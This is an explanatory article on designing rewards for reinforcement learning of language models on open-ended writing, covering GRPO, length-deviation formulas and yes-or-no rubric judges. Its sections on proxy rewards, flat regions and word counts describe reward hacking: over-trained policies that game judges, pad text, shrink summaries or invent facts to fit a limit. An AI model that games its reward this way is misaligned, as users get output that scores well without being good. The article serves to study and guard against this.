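# Rewarding Open-Ended Writing: Length Rewards, Yes-or-No Judge Criteria and How They Fail

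## How reinforcement learning rewards written text

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-reward actions more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that can already produce fluent text, and it has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can check a story that way, so a developer who wants a model to write better stories, essays or reports has to design the reward. Two common components are a score for how close the text comes to a requested length and pass-or-fail verdicts on its quality from a second language model.

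Take a request for a 400-word ghost story in the first person. The length target is 400 words. For quality, suppose the developer writes down four criteria, each a requirement that the second model checks separately:

- The narrator speaks in the first person from beginning to end.
- The haunting drives the events of the story.
- The setting is a specific place that a reader can picture.
- The ending grows out of a detail from earlier in the story.

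A short program could roughly check whether a story has a first-person narrator, but it can't check whether the ending follows from what came before, and two careful readers might disagree about that.

### The training loop

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle. The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces several responses. A reward function gives each response a single number as its score. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely, and moves on to the next prompts.

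Many recent experiments on writing use a version of this cycle that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and the group's own average reward serves as the expectation. For a group of *G* texts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of text *i* is

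$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around that mean. Suppose the policy writes four ghost stories, and the reward, however the developer has built it, comes to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.224.

| Story | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
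|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update makes stories A and B more probable and C and D less probable, and it pushes about three times as hard on A as on B. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the programmer calculates the standard deviation. The other common convention divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G*, which gives A an advantage of 1.16.

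In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a story (a word or a piece of one) gets the same advantage. If story D has a fine opening sentence, that sentence becomes less probable along with the rest of D. The policy can learn which part raised the reward only over many groups, because good openings turn up more often in high-scoring stories. Two limits keep a single group from changing the policy too much. The first is a cap on how much the update can gain from changing a token's probability. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and developers sometimes leave it out. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) set this penalty to zero when training a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words.

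The formula scores each reward only relative to its group. Adding 5 to every reward in the table leaves the advantages unchanged, and in a group of four dull stories, the least dull still gets a positive advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this reliance on comparison as the reason GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than older methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples for each mathematics question.

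If all the stories in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division still works.) Scores within a group can grow more alike during training, so *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model on short stories, placed one human-written story in each group beside five from the policy. The same reward function scores all six, but only the policy's five count towards the mean and standard deviation. The human story usually scores higher, especially early on, so the update keeps pulling the policy towards it.

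Ordinary GRPO has no such outside example, so the policy can learn only from what it writes itself. Clay and colleagues measured the effect of this limit with an artificial task. They rewarded models for producing one exact line from a film, with nothing for near misses. A 7-billion-parameter model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line learned to do so after about 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They also found that partial credit for near misses can get around this problem. The same problem applies to fiction. If the policy almost never ends a ghost story on a detail from its opening, a pass-or-fail reward for doing so has almost nothing to reinforce.

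### What a program can check

A mathematics answer can be rewarded by comparing it with the known answer, and a program by running tests. Wu and colleagues judge such rules generally infeasible for open-ended text, because its quality is subjective and has many dimensions. These dimensions also affect one another, which *Writer-R1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for open-ended writing, treats as the central problem. In a 400-word story, for example, a paragraph spent on the setting leaves less room to prepare the ending.

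Unlike most qualities of writing, length is something a program can measure without error. The designer only has to decide how much reward to give a 437-word response when the target is 400 words.

Before language models could assess text, researchers also tried to measure quality by counting. ROUGE, a long-standing measure for summaries, scores a text by the words and word sequences it shares with a human-written reference. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested ROUGE as a reward. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on explanations and general instructions, with answers averaging 185 words, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. Training on the ROUGE reward lowered the model's score from 3.59 to 3.37, while training with a small scoring model that had learned from 19,000 rated answers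 raised it from 3.59 to 3.98. A larger scoring model led to a similar score (3.99), but human readers found that the model trained with it tended to be long-winded. Few of these tasks resemble fiction, but word overlap would probably work even worse as a reward for ghost stories, since two good ones may share very little wording.

### Reward models, judges and rubrics

The approach that displaced word overlap was to learn the reward from people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of posts on the website Reddit. Contractors read pairs of summaries and picked the better one, and the full dataset came to 64,832 comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and puts out one number. For each pair, the training minimized

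$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other})\big)$$

where *r* is the network's number and σ is a function that squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's number rises above the other's. Finally they trained the policy against those numbers with PPO. Readers preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, managed 43%.

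A reward model of this kind gives a number without reasons. Rajendhran and colleagues list its drawbacks for fiction: it reduces every aspect of a story to one number, it needs its own training run, and it can become unreliable once the policy's stories no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. They instead used a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the text along with written instructions and returns an assessment. A judge needs no preference data, and the developer can change its criteria by editing the instructions. The judge was also cheap, accounting for about $60 of the just under $500 that each training run cost.

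The instructions usually take the form of a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt or a whole class of tasks, often weighted by importance. The four requirements for the ghost story are a small rubric. For each criterion, the judge may return a binary verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It may instead give a graded score on a longer scale, as the *POLARIS* judge did for six merits and ten faults of a story. Either way, the training program must turn the judge's output into one number per story before it can compute an advantage.

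Judges replaced reward models in stages. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on text according to a fixed list of principles. The general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a language model can either replace the human labelers who compare texts or supply the reward directly, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

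In 2025 several groups turned lists of criteria into rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. The policy produced 16 responses, a small judge scored them against the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. They also observed that a task with a checkable answer fits the same scheme, with a rubric whose only item is that the response matches the known answer. Their prompts came from medicine and science, where a rubric can list facts that a good response must contain, which is much harder to do for a ghost story.

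By 2026 at least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had dropped the older kind of reward model for tasks that are hard to check. The company reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used rubrics instead and had the policy itself act as the judge, with further training to improve its judging. Papers on writing have used more varied methods. *LongWriter-Zero* kept a reward model trained on human preferences and added separate rewards for length and format, while *Writer-R1* gives the policy a rubric to write from and scores the result with the same rubric.

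### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Training raises the score regardless of what produces it. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it only stands in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality, or while harming it. The term does not imply intent, because the update reinforces whatever scored well. If a judge tends to pass the criterion about the haunting whenever a story mentions the ghost often enough, the model will become more likely to write stories that mention the ghost in every other sentence, even if the haunting doesn't drive anything in them.

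In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. OpenAI, where the team worked, published an example in which a 28-year-old had asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained policy's summary was a misspelled rant with three question marks in a row and abuse at the end.

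The same project shows that a policy's flaws can come from human preferences as well as from errors in the reward model. Its summaries grew to the longest length allowed. The reward model was biased towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. But OpenAI reports that the human labelers also liked longer summaries, and that the policy adapted to this preference. Controlling for length reduced the share of readers who preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written ones from 70% to 65%, so most of the improvement did not come from length.

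Prompted judges remain imperfect rewards for writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe judges with rubrics as often imprecise. They also note that these judges stay fixed while the policy changes, which gives the policy time to find their errors. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word short stories, using the same model as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, scored the results in place of a human expert. The scores from Opus rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

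To see how much improvement had been possible, Ye and Benton also trained the policy directly on the stronger model's scores, which rose by 39 points out of 100. Training on the weak judge achieved 8% of that gain, or about three points, even though the researchers checked the policy at intervals and kept the version from just before the decline. These figures are based on Claude Opus 4.1's scores, and human readers might rank the stories differently. Training on the stronger judge also failed when it went on too long. The policy's stories became very similar, and the researchers had to choose by hand where to stop.

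## Rewarding closeness to a target length

Length-deviation rewards fall continuously as a text's length moves away from the target. Three published versions fall at different speeds, and one starts to fall only outside a tolerance band, a range around the target in which every text earns the full reward. For a 400-word target, a 437-word story earns 0.91 under one version, the full 1 under the version with the tolerance band and −0.011 under the third. Below, *L* is the length of the text and *c* the target.

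### The main formulas

The simplest approach subtracts the relative error from 1. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models to hit exact word counts with this clipped linear reward:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

A story that is 10% too long or too short loses 0.1. The reward falls to 0 at twice the target length and stays at 0 for longer texts. Among texts shorter than the target, only an empty one gets 0.

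Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used an exponential instead:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

The two formulas nearly agree for small errors but differ for large ones, because the exponential never reaches zero. With a 400-word target, the exponential gives 0.29 to a 900-word story and 0.14 to a 1,200-word story, while the clipped linear formula gives both zero.

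A third formula comes from work on reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers a mathematics problem. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to be able to set the length of this working, so they gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and added the penalty

$$-\alpha\,|L - c|$$

with α = 0.0003 and lengths in tokens. This penalty does not scale with the target. An error of 40 tokens costs 0.012 whether the target is 100 tokens or 4,000, whereas the clipped linear reward would take off 0.4 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

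If length were the only reward, this difference would mostly disappear under GRPO. All the texts in a group share the same *c*, so computing the advantages cancels the scale factors 1/*c* and α. Stories of 200, 360, 400 and 480 words get advantages of −1.60, +0.53, +1.07 and 0 from either formula. The scale matters when the length term is added to another reward. *L1* uses α = 0.0003, so a correct answer offsets a length error of about 3,300 tokens.

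Wu and colleagues built their length reward for *LongWriter-Zero* around a tolerance band from *a* to *b*, with a sloping side below it and another above:

$$R = \begin{cases} L/a & \text{if } L < a \\ 1 & \text{if } a \le L \le b \\ (M - L)/(M - b) & \text{if } L > b \end{cases}$$

*M* is a maximum length, at which the reward reaches zero. The table applies each formula to the 400-word ghost story and includes a pass/fail gate for contrast. It treats the *L1* penalty as if it counted words.

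| Reward | 200 words | 360 words | 400 words | 480 words | 900 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped linear | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Unscaled penalty, α = 0.0003 | −0.060 | −0.012 | 0 | −0.024 | −0.150 |
| Band of 360 to 440, maximum 2,000 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Pass/fail gate, 360 to 440 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The band formula penalizes overshooting very little. For a 400-word request, a 900-word story gets a higher reward than a 200-word one. The penalty for extra words shrinks as the maximum length rises, and raising the maximum from 2,000 words to 10,000 would lift the 900-word story's reward to 0.95. Wu and colleagues were training for texts of thousands of words, where the usual failure is to stop early, so a light penalty for overshooting made sense. For a 400-word request, it does little to discourage overlong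 stories, at least until other texts in the group fall inside the band.

Other designers have also penalized short texts more than long ones. In *LIFEBench*, a test of how well models follow length instructions, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored exact-length requests out of 100 with an exponential that falls two and a half times as fast below the target as above it. They reasoned that a reader can cut a text that is too long. With a 400-word target, a 360-word ghost story scores 61 and a 480-word one scores 67, although the second is twice as far off. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trained a model to imitate people's replies, also penalized responses more heavily for being too short.

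A reward that falls more gently above the target length than below it may be wrong for short fiction. *UniCreative* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for creative writing, found that policies tend to write too little when the piece should be long and too much when it should be short. A developer training on 400-word stories would have more use for a reward that falls steeply above the target.

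### "About", "within", "more than" and "between"

People don't always ask for an exact length. Hayato Fujikoshi and Takeshi Okadome compared length rewards for five kinds of instruction in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in Learning Prompt-based Length Control*. Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025) first define an error, *D*, that is zero whenever the text complies:

| Instruction | Error *D* |
|---|---|
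| Exactly *c* | \|*L* − *c*\| |
| About *c* | max(0, \|*L* − *c*\| − *δ*) |
| Within *c* | max(0, *L* − *c*) |
| More than *c* | max(0, *c* − *L*) |
| Between *a* and *b* | max(0, *a* − *L*, *L* − *b*) |

The margin *δ* is 10% of the target. For "about 400 words", a 437-word story has an error of 0 and a 480-word story has an error of 40. Replacing |*L* − *c*| with *D* extends any of the earlier formulas to these instructions, though for "between" the designer has to choose which length to divide by.

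"Within" and "more than" limit length in only one direction, so a 30-word ghost story complies with "within 400 words". Fujikoshi and Okadome therefore tried a second, weaker penalty for texts that comply but are far from the limit. For "within", it starts once the text is more than *δ* below the target. Their exponential version gives the 30-word story a reward of 0.19 instead of 1, while a 380-word story still gets the full reward.

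Wu and colleagues convert the length instruction into a narrow range. "No more than 2,000 words" becomes 1,800 to 2,000, and "at least 2,000 words" becomes 2,000 to 2,200. This seems a fair reading of what most people mean by a word limit, but it penalizes some texts that follow the user's instruction. A 1,500-word essay meets the first limit but scores only 0.83.

Aggarwal and Welleck's version for maximum lengths multiplies the reward for a correct answer by α(*c* − *L*) + 0.5, held between 0 and 1. A correct answer at the limit earns 0.5, one 1,000 tokens over earns 0.2, and answers under the limit earn more. This suits reasoning, where every token costs money and a shorter route to the right answer is better. It suits stories less well, because a ghost story that used 150 of its 400 words would usually be worse.

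At the other extreme, *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) set only a minimum length. Its length term is min(*L*/50, 1), which rises steadily up to 50 words and then stays at 1.

### Flat regions

A length reward provides no training signal when all the texts in a group fall on a flat part of its curve. Suppose the policy answers 400-word requests with stories of 900 to 1,500 words. The clipped linear reward is zero for all of them, so the update doesn't favor a 900-word story over a 1,500-word one. The exponential reward still ranks the shorter story higher. Li, Xu and colleagues saw such overshoots in early trials, where summaries ran to as much as five times the target length.

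A band can also be too wide to do anything. Rajendhran and colleagues set theirs from 15% below the target to 25% above it, but with minimum margins of 350 words below and 600 above. For the long stories they were training on, this works as intended, and a 4,000-word target gives a band of 3,400 to 5,000 words. For a 400-word target the minimums take over, and every story between 50 and 1,000 words would escape the length penalty. (A separate penalty applies to anything under 150 words.)

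A pass/fail length reward changes only at its limits, so every length within them earns the same score. Fireworks, a company that sells model training, used such a reward in *Reward-Driven Summarizer*, a demonstration for its customers. Its first reward gave a news summary 1 if it had at most 50 words and 0 if it was longer. The trained model reduced a report about a fatal explosion to a single ten-word sentence, which earned full reward.

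Fujikoshi and Okadome compared the reward shapes most directly. They used GRPO to train two models of about 1 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, to summarize news in English and Japanese, with targets of 50 to 150 words in English. They changed only the reward between runs. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test summaries that met the length instruction.

| Training reward | Llama, English | Llama, Japanese | Gemma, English | Gemma, Japanese |
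|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 34.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 28.9 |
| Pass/fail | 49.9 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Linear, flat for complying texts | 70.5 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 40.1 |
| Linear, sloping for complying texts too | 59.6 | 49.0 | 56.6 | 40.2 |
| Exponential, sloping for complying texts too | 61.2 | 50.2 | 57.4 | 43.4 |

The pass/fail reward did worst throughout, and in Japanese it didn't help at all. One likely reason is that a summary satisfies the "exactly" instruction only if it hits the precise number, so nearly every group would score all zeros.

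Which continuous reward works best is less clear. For Llama, the reward that gave all complying texts the same score produced the most compliance. Fujikoshi and Okadome explain that this reward lets the model play it safe, for example by writing a 50-word summary when asked to stay "within 100 words". The sloping rewards brought summaries closer to the limit, but more of them went slightly over. For Gemma, the exponential reward did best on both compliance and closeness to the limit, but its lead in English was 0.3 percentage points. They trained each model only once per reward, so a difference that small could be chance.

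A flat stretch in the length reward can also be useful. Stories within a tolerance band all get the same length reward, so the judge's verdicts determine which of them the update reinforces. A developer probably wants this if it doesn't matter whether the ghost story has 380 words or 410.

Even a hard length cutoff can work when another part of the reward rules out responses that are short but bad. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave correct mathematical answers a bonus of 0.5 if they were under a target length. This produced a better balance of accuracy and brevity than the sloping penalties they tested. A response that is too short to solve the problem is wrong, so it gets no bonus. With stories, the judge would have to rule out responses that are too short to be good.

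### Where the target comes from

When the user gives a target length, a program can read it from the prompt. Many writing requests don't include one, so the designer has to get the target from another source.

Wu and colleagues had a second language model, QwQ-32B, read each request and estimate a suitable length range. Their instructions gave examples, such as 800 to 1,000 words for a high school essay and 6,000 to 10,000 for an academic paper on green cities. A user who asks how to start writing a thesis should get 400 to 800 words of advice. If the request included a word count, the range was that count plus or minus 10%. The bounds were also supposed to be multiples of 100, which works for a 2,000-word essay (1,800 to 2,200) but not for a 400-word story (360 to 440).

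An estimated target length introduces some of the uncertainty that makes quality hard to score. The word count is still exact, but the target may be wrong. If QwQ-32B estimates that a ghost story should have 800 to 1,200 words, a concise 500-word story loses reward on every update.

The target length can also come from existing texts. Rajendhran and colleagues use the length the user requested, if there is one, and otherwise the length of the human-written story for that prompt. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* compares each response's length with that of the real person's reply. Li, Xu and colleagues worked out a single target length from a small validation set (examples held back for checking such choices).

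Developers can also write targets into the training prompts, in which case the spread of targets matters. Aggarwal and Welleck drew theirs evenly from 100 to 4,000 tokens. After 700 training steps, the average length of the working was within about 3% of the request on mathematics, and 20% to 40% off on other subjects. These averages somewhat understate the errors, because texts that run over and under cancel out. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used the same penalty and the same α on a 32-billion-parameter model, but with only a handful of targets, such as 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. The length errors shrank slowly, and the runs ended before the model could keep to a target precisely. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that *L1*'s maximum-length reward rose steadily when responses could have up to 4,096 tokens but fluctuated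 when they could have 16,384. They attributed the fluctuation to targets spread too thinly over the larger range.

### Words, characters and tokens

Users ask for a length in words, but models produce tokens, and English prose usually takes about four tokens for every three words. A policy that learned to write 400 tokens would therefore produce a story of about 300 words. Tokens are the natural unit for reasoning, where the target is meant to control cost. Li, Xu and colleagues also used tokens for summaries, after finding that a penalty based on the number of sentences controlled length less well.

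Tokens and words are easy to mix up. The Fireworks prompt asks for at most 50 tokens, but the reward's code splits the text at spaces and so counts words. The company describes its final summary as "exactly 47 tokens", but it has 36 words by the reward's count.

"Word" needs a definition too. Fujikoshi and Okadome count words in English and characters in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. *LARFT* counts each Chinese character as a word. In English, it counts each run of unaccented letters, digits, apostrophes and hyphens as a word, so "naïve" counts as two. A miscount like this hardly changes a sloping reward, but it can decide whether a response passes a pass/fail gate.

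### LARFT: training on length alone

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, March 2026) tests how much a length reward can achieve without any reward for quality. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3. Each model wrote four texts per prompt, and GRPO computed advantages from only the clipped linear reward.

The training set had 8,732 prompts in English and Chinese, which the researchers filtered from about 1.5 million. They took requests that the model DeepSeek-R1 had already answered and rewrote each one to specify that answer's exact length. The targets range from 10 to 4,000 words, and nearly two thirds are 500 words or less. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to remove tasks with a naturally fixed form, such as poems and slogans, but kept creative writing.

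They also added a second task. After the policy writes a text, the training program shows it the text again, prompts it for the word count, and trains it on the correct number. *LIFEBench*, which motivated this task, tested 26 models in 2025 and found that they could not accurately state how many words they had written. On requests for an exact length, 23 of them scored below 60 out of 100.

The counting task also avoids two weaknesses of GRPO. An update meant to correct length also changes everything else in the text, and GRPO reinforces a 700-word story written for a 400-word request if the other three stories in its group are even longer. The counting task always has a correct answer, and a story that missed its target is as useful an example as one that hit it. The task's training weight starts at 0.01 and shrinks to zero by the end, so that the length reward gradually takes over.

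The table compares the untrained models with models trained using GRPO on the length reward alone and models trained using the full method. The length score is the one from *LIFEBench*. For quality, a judge (DeepSeek-V3) rated answers to long writing requests on six aspects, including coherence and reading experience, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale.

| Model | Length: untrained | Length: GRPO only | Length: *LARFT* | Quality: untrained | Quality: GRPO only | Quality: *LARFT* |
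|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

A plain length reward clearly helps a model write closer to a target length. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the average error from 31% of the target to 17%, and the counting task brought it down to 11%. The paper's headline gain of 20.92 points is harder to interpret because it averages improvements in two scores out of 100 with a reduction in error measured in words.

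Training on examples of the right length did much worse than GRPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the length score of every model, and so did two specialized methods, Ruler and PositionID, which add length markers or word counts to the training text. Zhang, Du and colleagues suspect that imitation fails because the training data contains only good examples, so the model never learns when a text becomes too long.

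With the plain length reward, judged quality fell on three of the four models, by four points on the largest. With the counting task, it rose on three and fell by half a point on the fourth. It's encouraging that better length control did not have to make the writing worse. But the scores come from a judge rather than from readers, and one of the six aspects scored, breadth and depth, may favor texts simply because they are no longer too short.

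Some general abilities also declined. In the paper's results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on grade-school mathematics problems, although the text gives 2.02 points as the largest loss on its tests of knowledge, mathematics and science. Plain GRPO lowered the mathematics score about as much, to 74.2%, so the counting task probably didn't cause the drop. On a test of following instructions, the same model fell from 85.9% to 73.4% with plain GRPO, but only to 81.4% with the full method.

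Further experiments suggest that counting helps only when combined with the length reward. Models trained on counting alone controlled their length no better than before. After GRPO, these models beat those without the counting stage by about four points on average. Training on both together added another three points.

### What a word count leaves out

Two stories with the same number of words always earn the same length reward. Every scaled formula above gives 1 to a 400-word ghost story, but also to the sentence "The door creaked open" repeated a hundred times, a 250-word story padded with 150 words about the weather, and a story that breaks off mid-sentence at word 400. *UniCreative* describes meeting structural requirements like length as necessary but not sufficient for good writing.

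Aiming for the right length can even make the content worse. Fujikoshi and Okadome describe a trained model that was given at most 60 words to summarize an article about a woman's death in a rafting accident. Its 56-word summary earned full reward, but it made up her age and reported that her family was appealing against the verdict, although it was the four convicted men who had that right. The researchers suggest that the errors came from fitting more detail within the limit, and that no part of the reward depended on the facts.

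Two judges that did not know the length limits also rated the summaries. In English, the exponential reward lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating of the Llama model from 17.8 to 17.2 out of 20. The paper reports that quality improved in Japanese, based on measures of similarity to a reference summary, but both judges' ratings of the Llama model fell in Japanese too.

Padding is an easy way to reach a target length, so most designs discourage it. Zhang, Du and colleagues discard texts with excessive repetition before they compute advantages. Wu and colleagues penalize overlapping passages, since a policy can otherwise reach the required length with nearly identical paragraphs. Rajendhran and colleagues measure how many four-word sequences recur in a story, both overall and close together, and how many lines are duplicates. These checks catch literal repetition, but they would miss a scene retold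 in new words, or the repeated epilogues that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found in overlong stories.

Simple formulas do even less to ensure that a text makes sense or reaches an ending. Besides its 50-word minimum, the reward in the study of medical explanations favors a high share of different words and adds a fixed bonus if the text contains a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark. A list of fifty unrelated words with a full stop at the end would score the maximum on all these terms. A ghost story that broke off mid-sentence would still get the punctuation bonus if it contained one complete sentence.

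## Scoring quality with yes-or-no criteria

A judge has to decide whether a ghost story reaches a proper ending. In the simplest setup, the training program shows the judge the user's request, the finished story and one criterion, and asks for a yes or a no. It records 1 for yes or 0 for no, does the same for the other criteria, and combines the answers into one reward. Scoring four stories on four criteria takes 16 calls to the judge.

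*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for such a judge. It must answer YES or NO on a single criterion and ignore everything else, including its own opinions and outside knowledge. The template leaves out the user's request, so each criterion has to contain everything the judge needs. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for judging with rubrics, also requires a short reason with every verdict and lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer decides beforehand whether that answer counts as a fail, earns partial credit or is left out of the total.

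### From verdicts to a reward

The usual way to combine verdicts is a weighted average, which Gunjal and colleagues write as

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *v*ⱼ is the verdict on criterion *j* (1 or 0) and *w*ⱼ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Suppose the developer gives the four ghost-story criteria weights of 3, 3, 1 and 2, and the judge returns these verdicts:

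| Story | First person (3) | Haunting (3) | Setting (1) | Ending (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | +1.26 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.63 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.63 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.26 |

Each verdict is binary, but with these weights the reward can take ten values from 0 to 1. With equal weights it could take five. A reward computed from binary verdicts is therefore only sometimes binary itself.

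The first-person criterion has a third of the weight but doesn't affect the advantages, because all four stories pass it. The ending criterion doesn't affect them either, because all four stories fail it. Only the haunting and setting criteria affect what the policy can learn from this group.

A stricter design gives 1 to a story that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. Here all four stories would get 0, and the policy would learn nothing. A judge that gives one overall pass or fail, with no rubric, can cause the same problem.

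### Criteria for faults

Some criteria describe things a story should not do. Suppose the developer adds a criterion, with a weight of 1, against endings that reveal the haunting was a dream. The developer could score it in at least three ways. Gunjal and colleagues word such criteria as things to avoid, so a story without a dream ending earns the point. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights, which subtract a point when the fault is present, and raise any total below zero to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, treats a confirmed fault as a veto that cancels all other credit.

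| Scoring of the fault | Story A | Story A with a dream ending |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for avoiding it | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for committing it | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Veto | 0.78 | 0 |

Under GRPO, credit and penalty produce identical advantages unless a total falls below zero, because one reward is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. The veto is much harsher and probably suits a fault like plagiarism better than one like an overused plot device.

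A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight. In *MetaRubric* (2026), "met" means the fault is present, so its points are negative. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase faults as things avoided, but their sample rubrics are inconsistent. A medical item describes the fault itself, failing to mention the risk of correcting a patient's acidosis too quickly. A chemistry item requires the answer to avoid a certain false assumption. Both have a weight of −1, so a program that took the verdicts literally would penalize a chemistry answer for avoiding the false assumption.

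In their experiments on health questions, removing the fault criteria left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect the models that wrote the rubrics were poor at predicting the policy's typical faults. Removing the importance labels did no harm either (38.8%), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

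A judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single score. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, the judge gets the prompt, the response and all the criteria with their importance labels, and rates the response from 1 to 10. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, but can't tell from the score which criteria a response failed.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Several rewards for fiction fall between these levels. The judge in *Writer-R1* reads the whole rubric but gives each item its own graded score, and the program divides the sum by the maximum possible. If the scoring call fails,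 the text gets 0.4, which could be higher than the score of a story the judge disliked. Rajendhran and colleagues require evidence from the text for each graded score, while Ye and Benton have the judge write a critique before it gives a single number.

Using a separate call for each criterion is meant to keep one judgment from influencing another. Rao and Callison-Burch warn of halo effects, where one strong quality raises the scores for the rest. For example, a judge that has just given a story credit for its haunted lighthouse may score the ending too leniently. Separate verdicts also let a developer compare the judge with human readers on each criterion and find the criteria it gets wrong.

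On medical and scientific prompts, though, Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from the whole-rubric judge. They say fixed weights are easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. The whole-rubric judge also gave a graded score, while the separate calls gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

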